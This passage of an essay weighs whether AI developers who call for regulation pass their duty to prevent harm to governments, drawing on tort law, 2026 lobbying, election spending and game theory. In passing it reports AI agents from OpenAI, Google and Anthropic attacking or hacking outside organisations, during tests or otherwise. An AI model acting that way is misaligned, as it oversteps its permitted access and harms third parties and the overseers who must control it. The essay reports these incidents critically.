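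On 29 September he and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to voluntary safety standards, including independent audits (IBTimes UK, *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI*, 2026). Amodei welcomed the accord but argued that one company breaking its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Eleven weeks after his September essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

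Members of Congress have produced proposals instead. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a draft that two House members, one from each party, released in June. It would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks but would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. In late September, several senators from both parties pressed for makers as well as users to face civil and criminal liability when people misuse advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that in October a House Democrat proposed a draft that would make it easier to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a framework for catastrophic risks.

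Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is reworking a House bill called the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without her Republican co-author. The new version would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, and it would require disclosures and audits when AI systems do much of the work of building their successors.

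California's AI transparency law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. In Utah, the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia withdrew a similar bill in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. He argues that states have stepped in because Congress has not acted, but he would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

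Burnham's British government has come closest to accepting the duty to prevent harm. The Manchester Compact, the G20 agreement he proposed in November, has four principles, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). They are transparency, independent verification, people's ability to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, and public trust that AI serves good purposes. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and he has offered companies the help of Britain's AI Security Institute, the state body that tests advanced models.

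Under the compact, independent experts would check how developers manage the risks, which assumes that managing them is still the developers' job. The California law and Amodei's own plan are based on the same assumption. None of these measures would relieve developers of the duty to prevent harm. Regulation mostly turns a vague duty into specific, enforceable ones.

### Applying the factors to AI

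Most of the Restatement's factors count against shifting the duty to governments, including the extreme severity of the danger. The Court of Appeal refused to treat a warning as decisive when a machine endangered its operators' hands, so a judge would need an unusual reason to treat one as decisive when the danger is an epidemic.

The government's position is the factor that most favors developers. Only governments can negotiate a treaty with China or compel every company to comply. But governments don't possess the dangerous object, whereas the boy's parents in Arkansas could have thrown the blasting caps away. The American agency that is supposed to evaluate advanced AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press.

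Officials have heard about the danger in general terms, but developers know far more about particular models. When Burnham wanted to know how worried to be, he asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, according to the Prime Minister's Office. His advisers at the AI Security Institute believe AI's capabilities could exceed people's ability to control it, though they aren't certain.

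On 12 September a developer might reasonably have expected Washington to take proper care, but two days later it could not. The dispute in *Balido* was over whether Improved should have foreseen Olympic's neglect. AI developers don't have to foresee anything, because the president has told them what he will do. The lapse of time might help a manufacturer whose only mistake was 14 years ago, but it doesn't help AI developers, who are still training new models.

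A duty also can't pass to someone who isn't yet able to perform it. Amodei's September warning concerned the following six to twelve months, which end in September 2027. Burnham hopes to conclude his compact at the G20 summit in November 2027, and he has said that waiting for it would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Even if a government had promised to take over the whole problem, developers would remain responsible until it could act.

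### Officials who cannot be sued

The officials who supposedly received the duty to prevent harm often have no legal duty to do so. Since 1946 the Federal Tort Claims Act has let people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims about discretionary functions, "whether or not the discretion involved be abused". A person injured by AI could not recover damages for an agency's decision not to write a rule, and no court would order compensation for Congress's failure to pass a law.

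The Supreme Court applied the exception to safety regulation in *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984). After a fire in the lavatory of a Boeing 707 killed 124 people near Paris, the airline and victims' families argued that federal inspectors had been careless in certifying the aircraft. The Court found that the government had deliberately chosen to check manufacturers' work by sampling, and that this was a policy judgment courts should not second-guess. It also said that the manufacturer and operator are responsible for ensuring that an aircraft meets the safety rules, while the agency polices compliance. Amodei has asked for rules like those that govern aircraft, which leave the manufacturer's duty in place.

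*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited the discretionary function exception. Kevan Berkovitz was two months old when an oral polio vaccine gave him the disease and paralysed him. His family alleged that federal officials had licensed the vaccine without required test data and approved the release of a batch that did not meet safety standards. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case continue. It held that the exception does not cover an official's failure to follow a specific, mandatory instruction, and that it covers genuine choices only if they rest on considerations of public policy. So if Congress ordered an agency to block any model that failed a certain test, and the agency let one through, the victims might have a claim. But the agency's duty would come from the statute, and a developer cannot create that duty by asking for regulation.

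The US Constitution does not generally oblige a state to protect people from private violence either, even when its officials know about the danger. The Supreme Court held this by six votes to three in *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989). Social workers in Wisconsin had received repeated reports that a man was beating his small son, Joshua. They visited the home, noted suspicious injuries and left the boy there. When Joshua was four, his father beat him so badly that he suffered permanent brain damage. There is an exception when the state has taken someone into custody, and many lower courts recognize another when officials have created or increased the danger.

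European law expects more of governments. In *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that killed 39 people living nearby. Experts had reported the danger about two years earlier, and the authorities had done nothing effective. The court held that Turkey had violated the victims' right to life. After an AI disaster, a British or French family might cite this case to argue that a government with detailed warnings had failed to take reasonable steps. But public authorities in Istanbul were responsible for the tip, so the case doesn't show that a private company could transfer its own duty to a government by warning it.

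Officials' immunity doesn't make it legally impossible for the duty to shift to them. Olympic was also immune from Balido's suit, because California law limited her to workers' compensation, and Compton would still have released Improved from liability. But if the duty passed from a company that people can sue to officials they can't, the injured would lose their claim and get nothing in its place.

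A legislature could still choose to shift some liability away from developers. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that government-approved private bodies certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of the models. They would have to accept oversight to get this protection, whereas a developer that only calls for regulation has not yet accepted any.

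### The best argument for a shift

The best argument that it does relies on democracy more than on tort law. Everyone in a society should have a say in how much danger it accepts in return for cures and wealth. A company that decides this alone, even cautiously, decides for millions of people who never gave it that authority. Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". If he is right, a developer that explains the danger, proposes rules and then accepts the decision of elected officials has behaved as a private company should. Trump heard a specific request from the people who know the technology best and turned it down because of competition with China, so the decision is his.

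Professional ethics gives some support to the view that asking for regulation passes the duty to prevent harm to governments. Under the code of the National Society of Professional Engineers, an engineer whose safety judgment is overruled when lives are at stake must notify her employer or client and any other appropriate authority. An engineer who reports a cracked bridge to the highway department and has no power to close it has done most of what she owes the people who drive across it.

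But developers can close the bridge themselves. Trump has allowed and encouraged them to build, but he has not required it, so a company that slowed down would not be disobeying him. The argument that responsibility passes to the government would be much stronger if he used emergency powers to order Anthropic to train a larger model. Much of the responsibility would then be his, although people who act under orders can still be to blame for what they do.

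The democratic argument also creates a problem for the developers. If only society may decide whether to run the risk, a company that runs it before society has decided is making that decision itself. Someone who thinks a question belongs to others would normally wait for their answer. OpenAI's November statement describes as a question for society how far AI should surpass people, but treats continued building as settled.

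Officials are to blame as well. Trump could have ordered an investigation even if he distrusted the people warning him, and he had some reason to. According to VandeHei and Allen, David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, because large companies can absorb the costs and small ones can't. That may be a good reason to write different rules, but not to write none, since a danger can be real even when the person describing it stands to gain.

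Governments' blame adds to the developers' blame and doesn't reduce it, as the case of Joshua DeShaney shows. Many people, including the dissenting judges, thought the social workers had failed him terribly. But nobody thought this made his father, who went to prison, less guilty.

Still, if a company has sincerely done all it could to obtain a law and the government refuses, officials are to blame for the law's absence, though the company remains responsible for what it builds without one. The companies' sincerity can be judged partly by what they have lobbied for. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout argues that they have sought immunity from the laws against collusion, a regulator of their own, and federal rules that would override the states', and that these would exempt AI from laws that already apply to it. According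 to InfoCom, Amodei's November plan differs in that it would let states impose stricter rules and leave tort liability in place.

### Can one firm slow down alone?

Developers could answer that they would gladly stop if they could, but that a company that slows down alone only loses to its rivals. In the table below, two firms each choose whether to slow down or race. The points represent money and market position, and the percentages are the chance of a catastrophe. All the numbers are invented.

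| | Firm B slows down | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3; risk 2% | A gets 0, B gets 4; risk 10% |
| Firm A races | A gets 4, B gets 0; risk 10% | A gets 1, B gets 1; risk 18% |

Whatever Firm B does, Firm A earns one more point by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 1 point each, though they would get 3 each if both slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it is the situation Amodei has in mind when he argues that only a law can make everyone comply. Neither firm can fine the other, but the government could fine each racing firm two points. Racing would then earn 2 instead of 4 if the other firm slowed down, and −1 instead of 1 if it raced, so slowing down would be the better choice in both cases.

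But the points leave out the catastrophe, which the companies' leaders say they want to avoid. Suppose Firm A's chief executive considers a catastrophe as bad as losing *L* points. In this table, A always loses one point by slowing down and always cuts the risk by eight percentage points, so slowing down is worthwhile if 0.08 × *L* is greater than 1, or *L* is above 12.5. That is about three times the best commercial result in the table, and anyone who thinks a catastrophe might kill everybody should consider it far worse than that. On these numbers, a chief executive who believed his own warnings would slow down even if no other firm did.

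His best reply is that the table misstates the risks. If A slows down, its customers, investors and engineers may move to B, and the danger will come from B's models instead. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the same problem between countries. If the United States paused and China didn't, the risk might be no lower, and Chinese systems would eventually overtake American ones.

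We can represent this by setting the risk at 18% whenever at least one firm races. A firm that slows down alone now loses a point without reducing the risk. If the other firm has slowed down, joining it cuts the risk by 16 percentage points, which outweighs the lost point for any firm whose *L* is above 6.25. Each firm therefore wants to slow down if the other does and to race if the other races. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The firms could settle into both racing or both slowing down.

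A prisoner's dilemma requires someone to punish the firm that races, whereas in an assurance game each firm mainly needs proof that the other has slowed down. The firms can provide much of that proof themselves by admitting outside inspectors or publishing measurements. OpenAI seemed to describe an assurance game in November, when it complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". It published figures on its own models' progress as a first step.

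Real life is harder than the situation in either table, because there are more than two developers, some are in China, and antitrust law limits what American competitors can agree among themselves. Governments can do a great deal about these problems, so they do have a duty to act. But a developer that says it is trapped should be able to say which of the two traps it is in. If it believes its own warnings and is waiting only for its rivals, it can publicly promise to slow down when they do, and let outsiders check.

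Some philosophers think that racing can be wrong even if slowing down alone would change nothing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined two people shooting a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither person made a difference to whether he died, but Parfit concluded that both acted wrongly because together they killed him. The comparison is unfair to a firm whose presence makes the race safer, as Amodei claims Anthropic's does. He argues that when candidates choose Anthropic for its safety practices, rivals copy those practices. If this is true, it is a real defence, but it depends on Anthropic's effect on the industry and would be just as good if Anthropic had never asked a government for anything.

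### Duties that don't depend on rivals

The coordination argument covers only some of what developers ought to do. Slowing the whole industry, limiting how capable any system may become, and halting when safeguards fall behind all work much better if everyone joins in. But a company doesn't need its rivals' cooperation to keep its software agents from attacking other people's computers, protect its models from theft, test them before using them internally, and report accidents promptly. These precautions cost money and may lose the company some customers, but they are still worth taking when a rival neglects them.

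The summer's attack on Hugging Face is a good example. OpenAI didn't need Anthropic's cooperation, or a law, to contain its own agents.

A company can sometimes slow down even if its competitors don't. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that Anthropic has delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. These delays were short, and a company might not survive a pause of several years. It is therefore more accurate to say that no firm can slow down alone for very long without losing its place at the front than to say that no firm can slow down alone at all. Whether a firm ought to accept that loss depends on how large the danger is.

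### Whom people punish when someone delegates a choice

A call for regulation might shift blame in practice, whether or not it should. The economists Björn Bartling and Urs Fischbacher tested a related idea in *Shifting the Blame* (2012), with groups of four players. One player could choose a fair division, which gave everyone 5 points, or an unfair one, which gave him and a second player 9 points each and the other two 1 each. He could also let the second player choose. One of the other two, picked at random, could then give up a point to take up to seven points away from the other players.

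When the first player chose the unfair division himself, most of the punishment fell on him. When he delegated and the second player chose it, most of the punishment fell on the second player. First players also delegated much more often when punishment was possible than when it wasn't, which suggests that many were trying to avoid it. Bartling and Fischbacher found that the best predictor of punishment was how much each player's decision had raised the chance of an unfair result.

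People's willingness to punish is not a reliable guide to who is responsible. If a developer asked a government to decide and things went wrong, the public might well turn on the government, but that would not show that responsibility had shifted. In *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary* (2013), Regine Oexl and Zachary Grossman tested a variation in which the second player could choose only between two unfair divisions. The others still punished him more, and the first player less, than when the first player had chosen directly. An underfunded agency with no power to stop a training run could be treated the same way after an AI disaster.

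The experiment also differs from the developers' situation because the first player hands the decision to the second and can't take it back. A developer that asks for regulation and doesn't get it still decides whether to train its next model. To do what the first player did, it would have to let someone else make that decision and abide by the answer. It could do this without waiting for Congress by signing a contract that gives an outside body the right to block the training.

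## Have the companies acted as their warnings imply?

A call for regulation shifts less responsibility if the company making it also works to defeat the rules, or could do alone what it asks governments to require. Suppose a factory owner tells the town council that his chimney is poisoning people and that only a by-law can stop it. If he then pays for the campaign of a councillor who opposes smoke limits, he shares the blame when no by-law passes. And if he could have fitted a filter that week, the lack of a by-law doesn't explain why he failed to fit one.

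Neither kind of conduct proves a warning false, because people who believe in a danger often resist rules that would cost them money. But a company that wants to blame officials for failing to act has to show that it didn't contribute to that failure.

### OpenAI and particular laws

In September 2022, before it released ChatGPT, OpenAI lobbied European Union officials on the draft AI Act with a paper that TIME published the following June. OpenAI argued that GPT-3, the model it was then selling, was not itself a high-risk system but could be put to high-risk uses. The company told TIME that officials had asked for its comments.

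In May 2023, two days after OpenAI called for international oversight of superintelligence, Altman said in London that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI law but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. He withdrew the threat within days. The positions are consistent, because OpenAI's proposal exempted models below a high threshold, but the company was resisting rules on the products it sold while asking for strict rules on systems that nobody had built.

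That distinction doesn't explain OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024. The bill dealt with catastrophes and would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, submit to audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that the federal government should regulate frontier AI instead. Wiener replied that he too would prefer Congress to act but didn't expect it to. Two former OpenAI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation, but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". Google and Meta also objected to the bill, while Musk supported it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

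In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in return for relief from state laws. There are decent reasons to prefer one national law to fifty state laws, but this proposal would have replaced binding rules with optional ones. That August, while California was considering SB 53, the transparency law now in force, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. It also subpoenaed Encode, a nonprofit campaigning for the bill. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer there, said the subpoena demanded his private messages about SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that the company wanted to know who was funding Encode, which had taken Elon Musk's side in his lawsuit against OpenAI.

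OpenAI has since asked for mandatory national rules, which is a real change. It did so after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, when voters were angry about AI and states were passing their own laws. OpenAI could point to its 2023 proposal as proof that it had always wanted some binding rules, but between 2023 and 2025 it resisted most of those that legislators wrote.

### Money in the 2026 elections

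Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed Trump's voluntary safety accord on the company's behalf in September. He and his wife, Anna, had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) describes it as campaigning against candidates who want stricter AI regulation or limits on data centres.

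Its most prominent target was Alex Bores, the author of New York's AI safety law, who lost a Democratic primary for Congress in Manhattan. Public First, a rival network that favours stricter regulation, supported him. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million on that race, out of $50.7 million on all the primaries. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives a somewhat higher total, with about $15 million spent for Bores and $8 million against him.

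OpenAI says the Brockmans gave the money in a personal capacity. That is a fair point about the company, and many of its employees evidently disliked the donation. After Bores's defeat, they pressed Brockman until he dropped a planned second gift of $25 million. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) traces their campaign through internal messages. But the reason Brockman gave staff, quoted in Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'*, was that the super PAC reflected on OpenAI and had become a distraction. He didn't say he disagreed with its aims. He had written in 2025 that being pro-AI doesn't mean being anti-regulation, and a spokesman for Leading the Future told Reuters that the group wants a strong national framework. Its choice of Bores as its main opponent makes that hard to believe, since he had written the kind of law such a framework would need to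 contain.

Anthropic's money supported the other side. Sledge reports that Amodei gave $1 million to Public First and that the company gave millions to a nonprofit linked to it, on condition that none of the money be spent on elections. By its own figures, Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. Such spending is what one would expect from people who want the regulation they ask for, but it also leaves the legislators who will write the rules indebted to a company's allies.

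Equal political spending by a bill's supporters and opponents doesn't have equal effects. A federal bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so opponents need far fewer allies in Congress than supporters do. Anyone who helps elect the minority that blocks a bill bears some responsibility for its failure.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Until the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's lobbying matched its warnings better than OpenAI's did. Anthropic did ask legislators in July 2024 to amend SB 1047 so that the state couldn't act before harm had occurred. After they amended the bill, Amodei told Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. But Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in 2025, and Amodei says it had argued for a stronger version. He also wrote in *The New York Times* against a proposed ten-year moratorium on AI regulation,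 according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. In 2026 the company fought the Illinois liability exemption that OpenAI supported. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that Anthropic's June 2026 framework would have let federal law override state law only if the federal rules were at least as strict.

On 16 October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill, and found it weaker on the most important points. Under the draft, outside evaluators could certify themselves, although the June framework had included a system for rating and assigning evaluators so that developers couldn't choose a lenient one. The Commerce Department could never set standards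 for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. The draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois and stopped state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

The federal power to block a model was also narrow. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the department would have had to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model could be expected to cause a disaster soon, with damage above $1 billion or more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The judge would have had to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of not blocking it.

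In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz also objected to the timing. He thought Anthropic was using the last weeks of a Republican Congress to remove important state laws, and he concluded that it feared enforcement against itself more than a government too weak to enforce rules against everyone.

Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, took a kinder view. He called the draft a fairly reasonable safety bill and more than other frontier developers had proposed, and he praised its provisions on auditors' access to information. He also suggested that the shutdown power may have been kept weak in good faith, because a president who disliked a particular company might abuse a stronger one. Anthropic had reason to worry about this, having already clashed with the Pentagon. But distrust of one president doesn't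 explain why the department could never write standards, or why the states, which had no part in that clash, should lose the power to suspend a model.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said that the draft left out some things the company wanted and that Anthropic would revise the wording on state law. Mowshowitz quotes him in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* and replies that a company's opening offer is supposed to be what it is asking for. Amodei's November plan would leave states mostly free to go further than federal law. If Anthropic now lobbies for that, the October draft was a bad mistake that it corrected under pressure. Whether it does will become clear in the new Congress, when the companies will have to tell particular legislators which provisions they can accept.

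### Pledges, pauses and delays

A developer can hold back its own models without a law requiring it, and both companies have done so. They have also loosened promises to hold models back.

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which required stronger safeguards for more capable models and committed the company to pausing if the safeguards fell behind. In May 2025 Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had released a model at its third level of risk without first defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that commitment. In February 2026 it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, told TIME that stopping training while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone. Amodei has defended the change as necessary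 flexibility.

The reasoning may be sound, but the company dropped its promise to slow down in the case where it would have been hardest to keep, when the company is not far ahead. A company with a large lead hardly needs to make that promise, because it can slow down more easily.

Later the same year Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos models. It had them in February but limited them to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June, when better safeguards were ready. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei estimated Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. A rival could have used those four months to catch up, so this is the best evidence that Anthropic will give up a competitive advantage to act on its warnings.

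The delay of November 2026 was a smaller sacrifice. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It wanted time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how reliably they follow human intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company is also moving more than 100 employees, including several senior leaders, from building models to safety and security.

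Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, an engineer's critical blog post, noted that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original schedule. The October prospectus had already told investors about a delay of more than a month, so part of Amodei's announcement was already public. But a company can be sued for a false statement in a prospectus, which is good reason to believe that some work was delayed. The post also listed Anthropic's product releases that autumn, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading.

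Six weeks is also short given how fast the company is moving. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had studied Anthropic's internal data that autumn and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Even if all of Anthropic's work had stopped for six weeks, a company moving twice as fast would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress in a year as it would have at its earlier pace.

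Anthropic is also trying out the waiting period that Amodei wants Congress to require between models, but for 14 days instead of 60 to 90. Alignment and security work is exempt, and the company decides what counts. Anthropic might lose its place at the front if it waited longer, as the coordination argument predicts. But that argument is no reason not to have an outside evaluator check whether the company keeps to its 14 days.

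OpenAI paused training in response to incidents. It stopped part of its training for two weeks in August after the attack on Hugging Face, and in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after further incidents with its agents. It called the cost real but gave no figure. It also abandoned the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Abandoning the release was probably the most expensive of these decisions, because OpenAI's revenue depends on selling its newest model. But any careful manufacturer would hold back a product that failed its tests, whether or not it believed the technology could cause human extinction.

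### Capture, advertising and cartels

Some people think the warnings are a business strategy. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, reported the accusation but judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern.

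Sacks usually complains that rules crush small firms, but Anthropic's published proposals would exempt start-ups. According to Baker Botts, they would cover only companies that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an AI research budget above $1 billion. Anthropic also asked to keep full tort liability for itself, which a firm that simply wanted to burden its rivals wouldn't do. The October draft is better evidence of capture, but of a kind Sacks didn't allege, because its provisions would have protected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google from the government.

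Warnings of danger can also serve as advertising, because people who hear that a model might take over the internet are likely to conclude that it is powerful. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that Amodei would face this accusation as soon as he published his June proposals. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day it announced its delay, eleven days after the largest initial public offering on record. The rise suggests that investors didn't regard the delay as expensive, though index funds had to buy the shares that day because a major stock index was adding them. The rise also doesn't show why Amodei made the proposals.

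Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI is already doing, including its use in war, and that this suits the companies (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). The companies' handling of their own accidents lends her some support. Google disclosed in September that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a test in May, but only after *The Wall Street Journal* had asked. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and published its finding that Claude had hacked three organisations, but it also told Congress in a letter, which it later walked back, that such incidents were best understood as the result of misconfiguration. A company that wanted to advertise danger would have publicised these events more. The companies seem more comfortable discussing what AI might do in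 the future than their own products' accidents.

*'I told you so' will be too late*, a *Financial Times* column republished in The Irish Times, lists further suspicions: the leaders may want relief from a very expensive race, a cosy cartel with tame regulators, or a way to head off rules written by outsiders. The columnist finds these suspicions natural but still supports the slowdown, noting that governments rightly regulate banks, drug makers and nuclear power. The cartel charge can't be settled on present evidence. An agreement to train fewer or smaller models would reduce the danger and also save every member billions of dollars, so honest and dishonest companies would both sign it. The agreement would be easier to trust if outsiders could verify the limits and the companies still competed on price.

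There is much more evidence that the companies want to forestall tougher rules. OpenAI asked Congress to act when California was about to, and then asked for a voluntary federal arrangement that would override state laws. Anthropic circulated its draft when stronger state laws were close and a Democratic majority was likely. In each case the company had other reasons, and Anthropic's opposition to the 2025 moratorium is evidence against this motive. But both have offered legislators weaker rules when stronger ones looked possible.

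### Should Amodei set the pace?

Dave Karpf, who has written for years about technology executives' manifestos, accepts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei is sincere but thinks he shouldn't decide how fast AI develops. Karpf argues that Amodei's fears clearly come second to his commercial ambitions, because he wasn't worried enough to delay going public. Each of Amodei's September proposals would also benefit Anthropic, for example by making rivals adopt tests it already runs.

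Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires those supervisors to be there, and they are backed by the threat of large fines. Evaluators at Anthropic would be paid much less than the engineers working beside them, and Karpf expects many of them to apply for jobs there. He thinks the closer comparison is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in fraud.

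Two months later Amodei proposed writing the evaluators' role into law, and said that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. That answers part of Karpf's complaint. But according to Mowshowitz, evaluators haven't received all the access the companies promised, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

Amodei's general defence is his "Race to the Top" theory that a responsible company at the front of the field can pull its rivals towards better practices. In October, Calvin challenged him with a list of nine things Anthropic had recently done, including $500 billion of computing deals, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, the weaker scaling policy and the draft bill. Amodei answered with nine decisions that had cost the company money, including the Mythos delay, strict safeguards against biological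 weapons and a refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled firms. He called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business. He agreed that Anthropic could have handled the draft bill and the letter to Congress better, and took responsibility for them.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that both lists are largely right. He credits the company with real sacrifices, though he suspects that circumstances forced some of them. He also thinks a developer can be the best available and still be inadequate. Prominent safety researchers have gone further and broken with Anthropic, arguing that it has pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself.

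There is some evidence that rivals copy Anthropic. Other leading developers published safety frameworks after its first one in 2023, and OpenAI matched its promise on embedded evaluators. But copying a framework takes little effort, and rivals can copy weaker commitments as easily as stronger ones. Amodei concedes a tension in the strategy, which works best for the leading company even though a leader also speeds everyone up. In a footnote he adds that it still works to some extent for a company that is behind. That weakens the case for staying in front, and it fits poorly with Anthropic's remark in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place", which was also on Calvin's list.

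Comparing today's AI industry with one in which Anthropic had never existed would decide the matter, but nobody can observe the second. Mowshowitz instead asks Amodei to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant developer in every country joined it. Amodei has given three reasons against pausing: authoritarian states might get ahead, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes that careful developers can build it safely. Only the first depends on what rivals do. If the other two would be enough for him to oppose a pause, competition isn't the main reason Anthropic keeps building.

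## Can a company's warnings be used as evidence against it?

In November 2026, four nonprofits and then the state of California sued AI companies in San Francisco, and both quoted the companies' own warnings against them. A warning is good evidence that the speaker knew of a danger, but a plaintiff usually has to prove much more than that.

### Four states of mind

American criminal law grades many wrongs by what the wrongdoer had in mind. The most influential scheme is section 2.02 of the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for state legislatures. For a person who causes a harm, it ranks four states of mind from most to least serious:

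- *Purpose*: she wants to cause the harm.
- *Knowledge*: she is practically certain that her conduct will cause it.
- *Recklessness*: she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of causing it, in a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in her situation.
- *Negligence*: she should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't, in a gross departure from the care a reasonable person would take.

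Suppose a contractor blows up a disused warehouse and kills a man who was asleep inside. He acted purposely if he wanted to kill the man, and knowingly if he had just seen the man go in. He acted recklessly if he knew that homeless people often slept there and didn't check. He was negligent if he didn't realize someone might be inside but should have.

Suppose the contractor had emailed a colleague that morning to say that someone might be sleeping in the warehouse. He could no longer claim that he hadn't thought of it, so the email would help a prosecutor prove recklessness. But she would still have to show that the chance of someone being inside was substantial, and that he had no good reason to take it (a good reason might be that the building was about to fall on a school). She would also have to show that the explosion killed the man, who might have died of an overdose the night before.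 And if the contractor had sent people to search every floor after writing the email, he could argue that he hadn't disregarded the risk.

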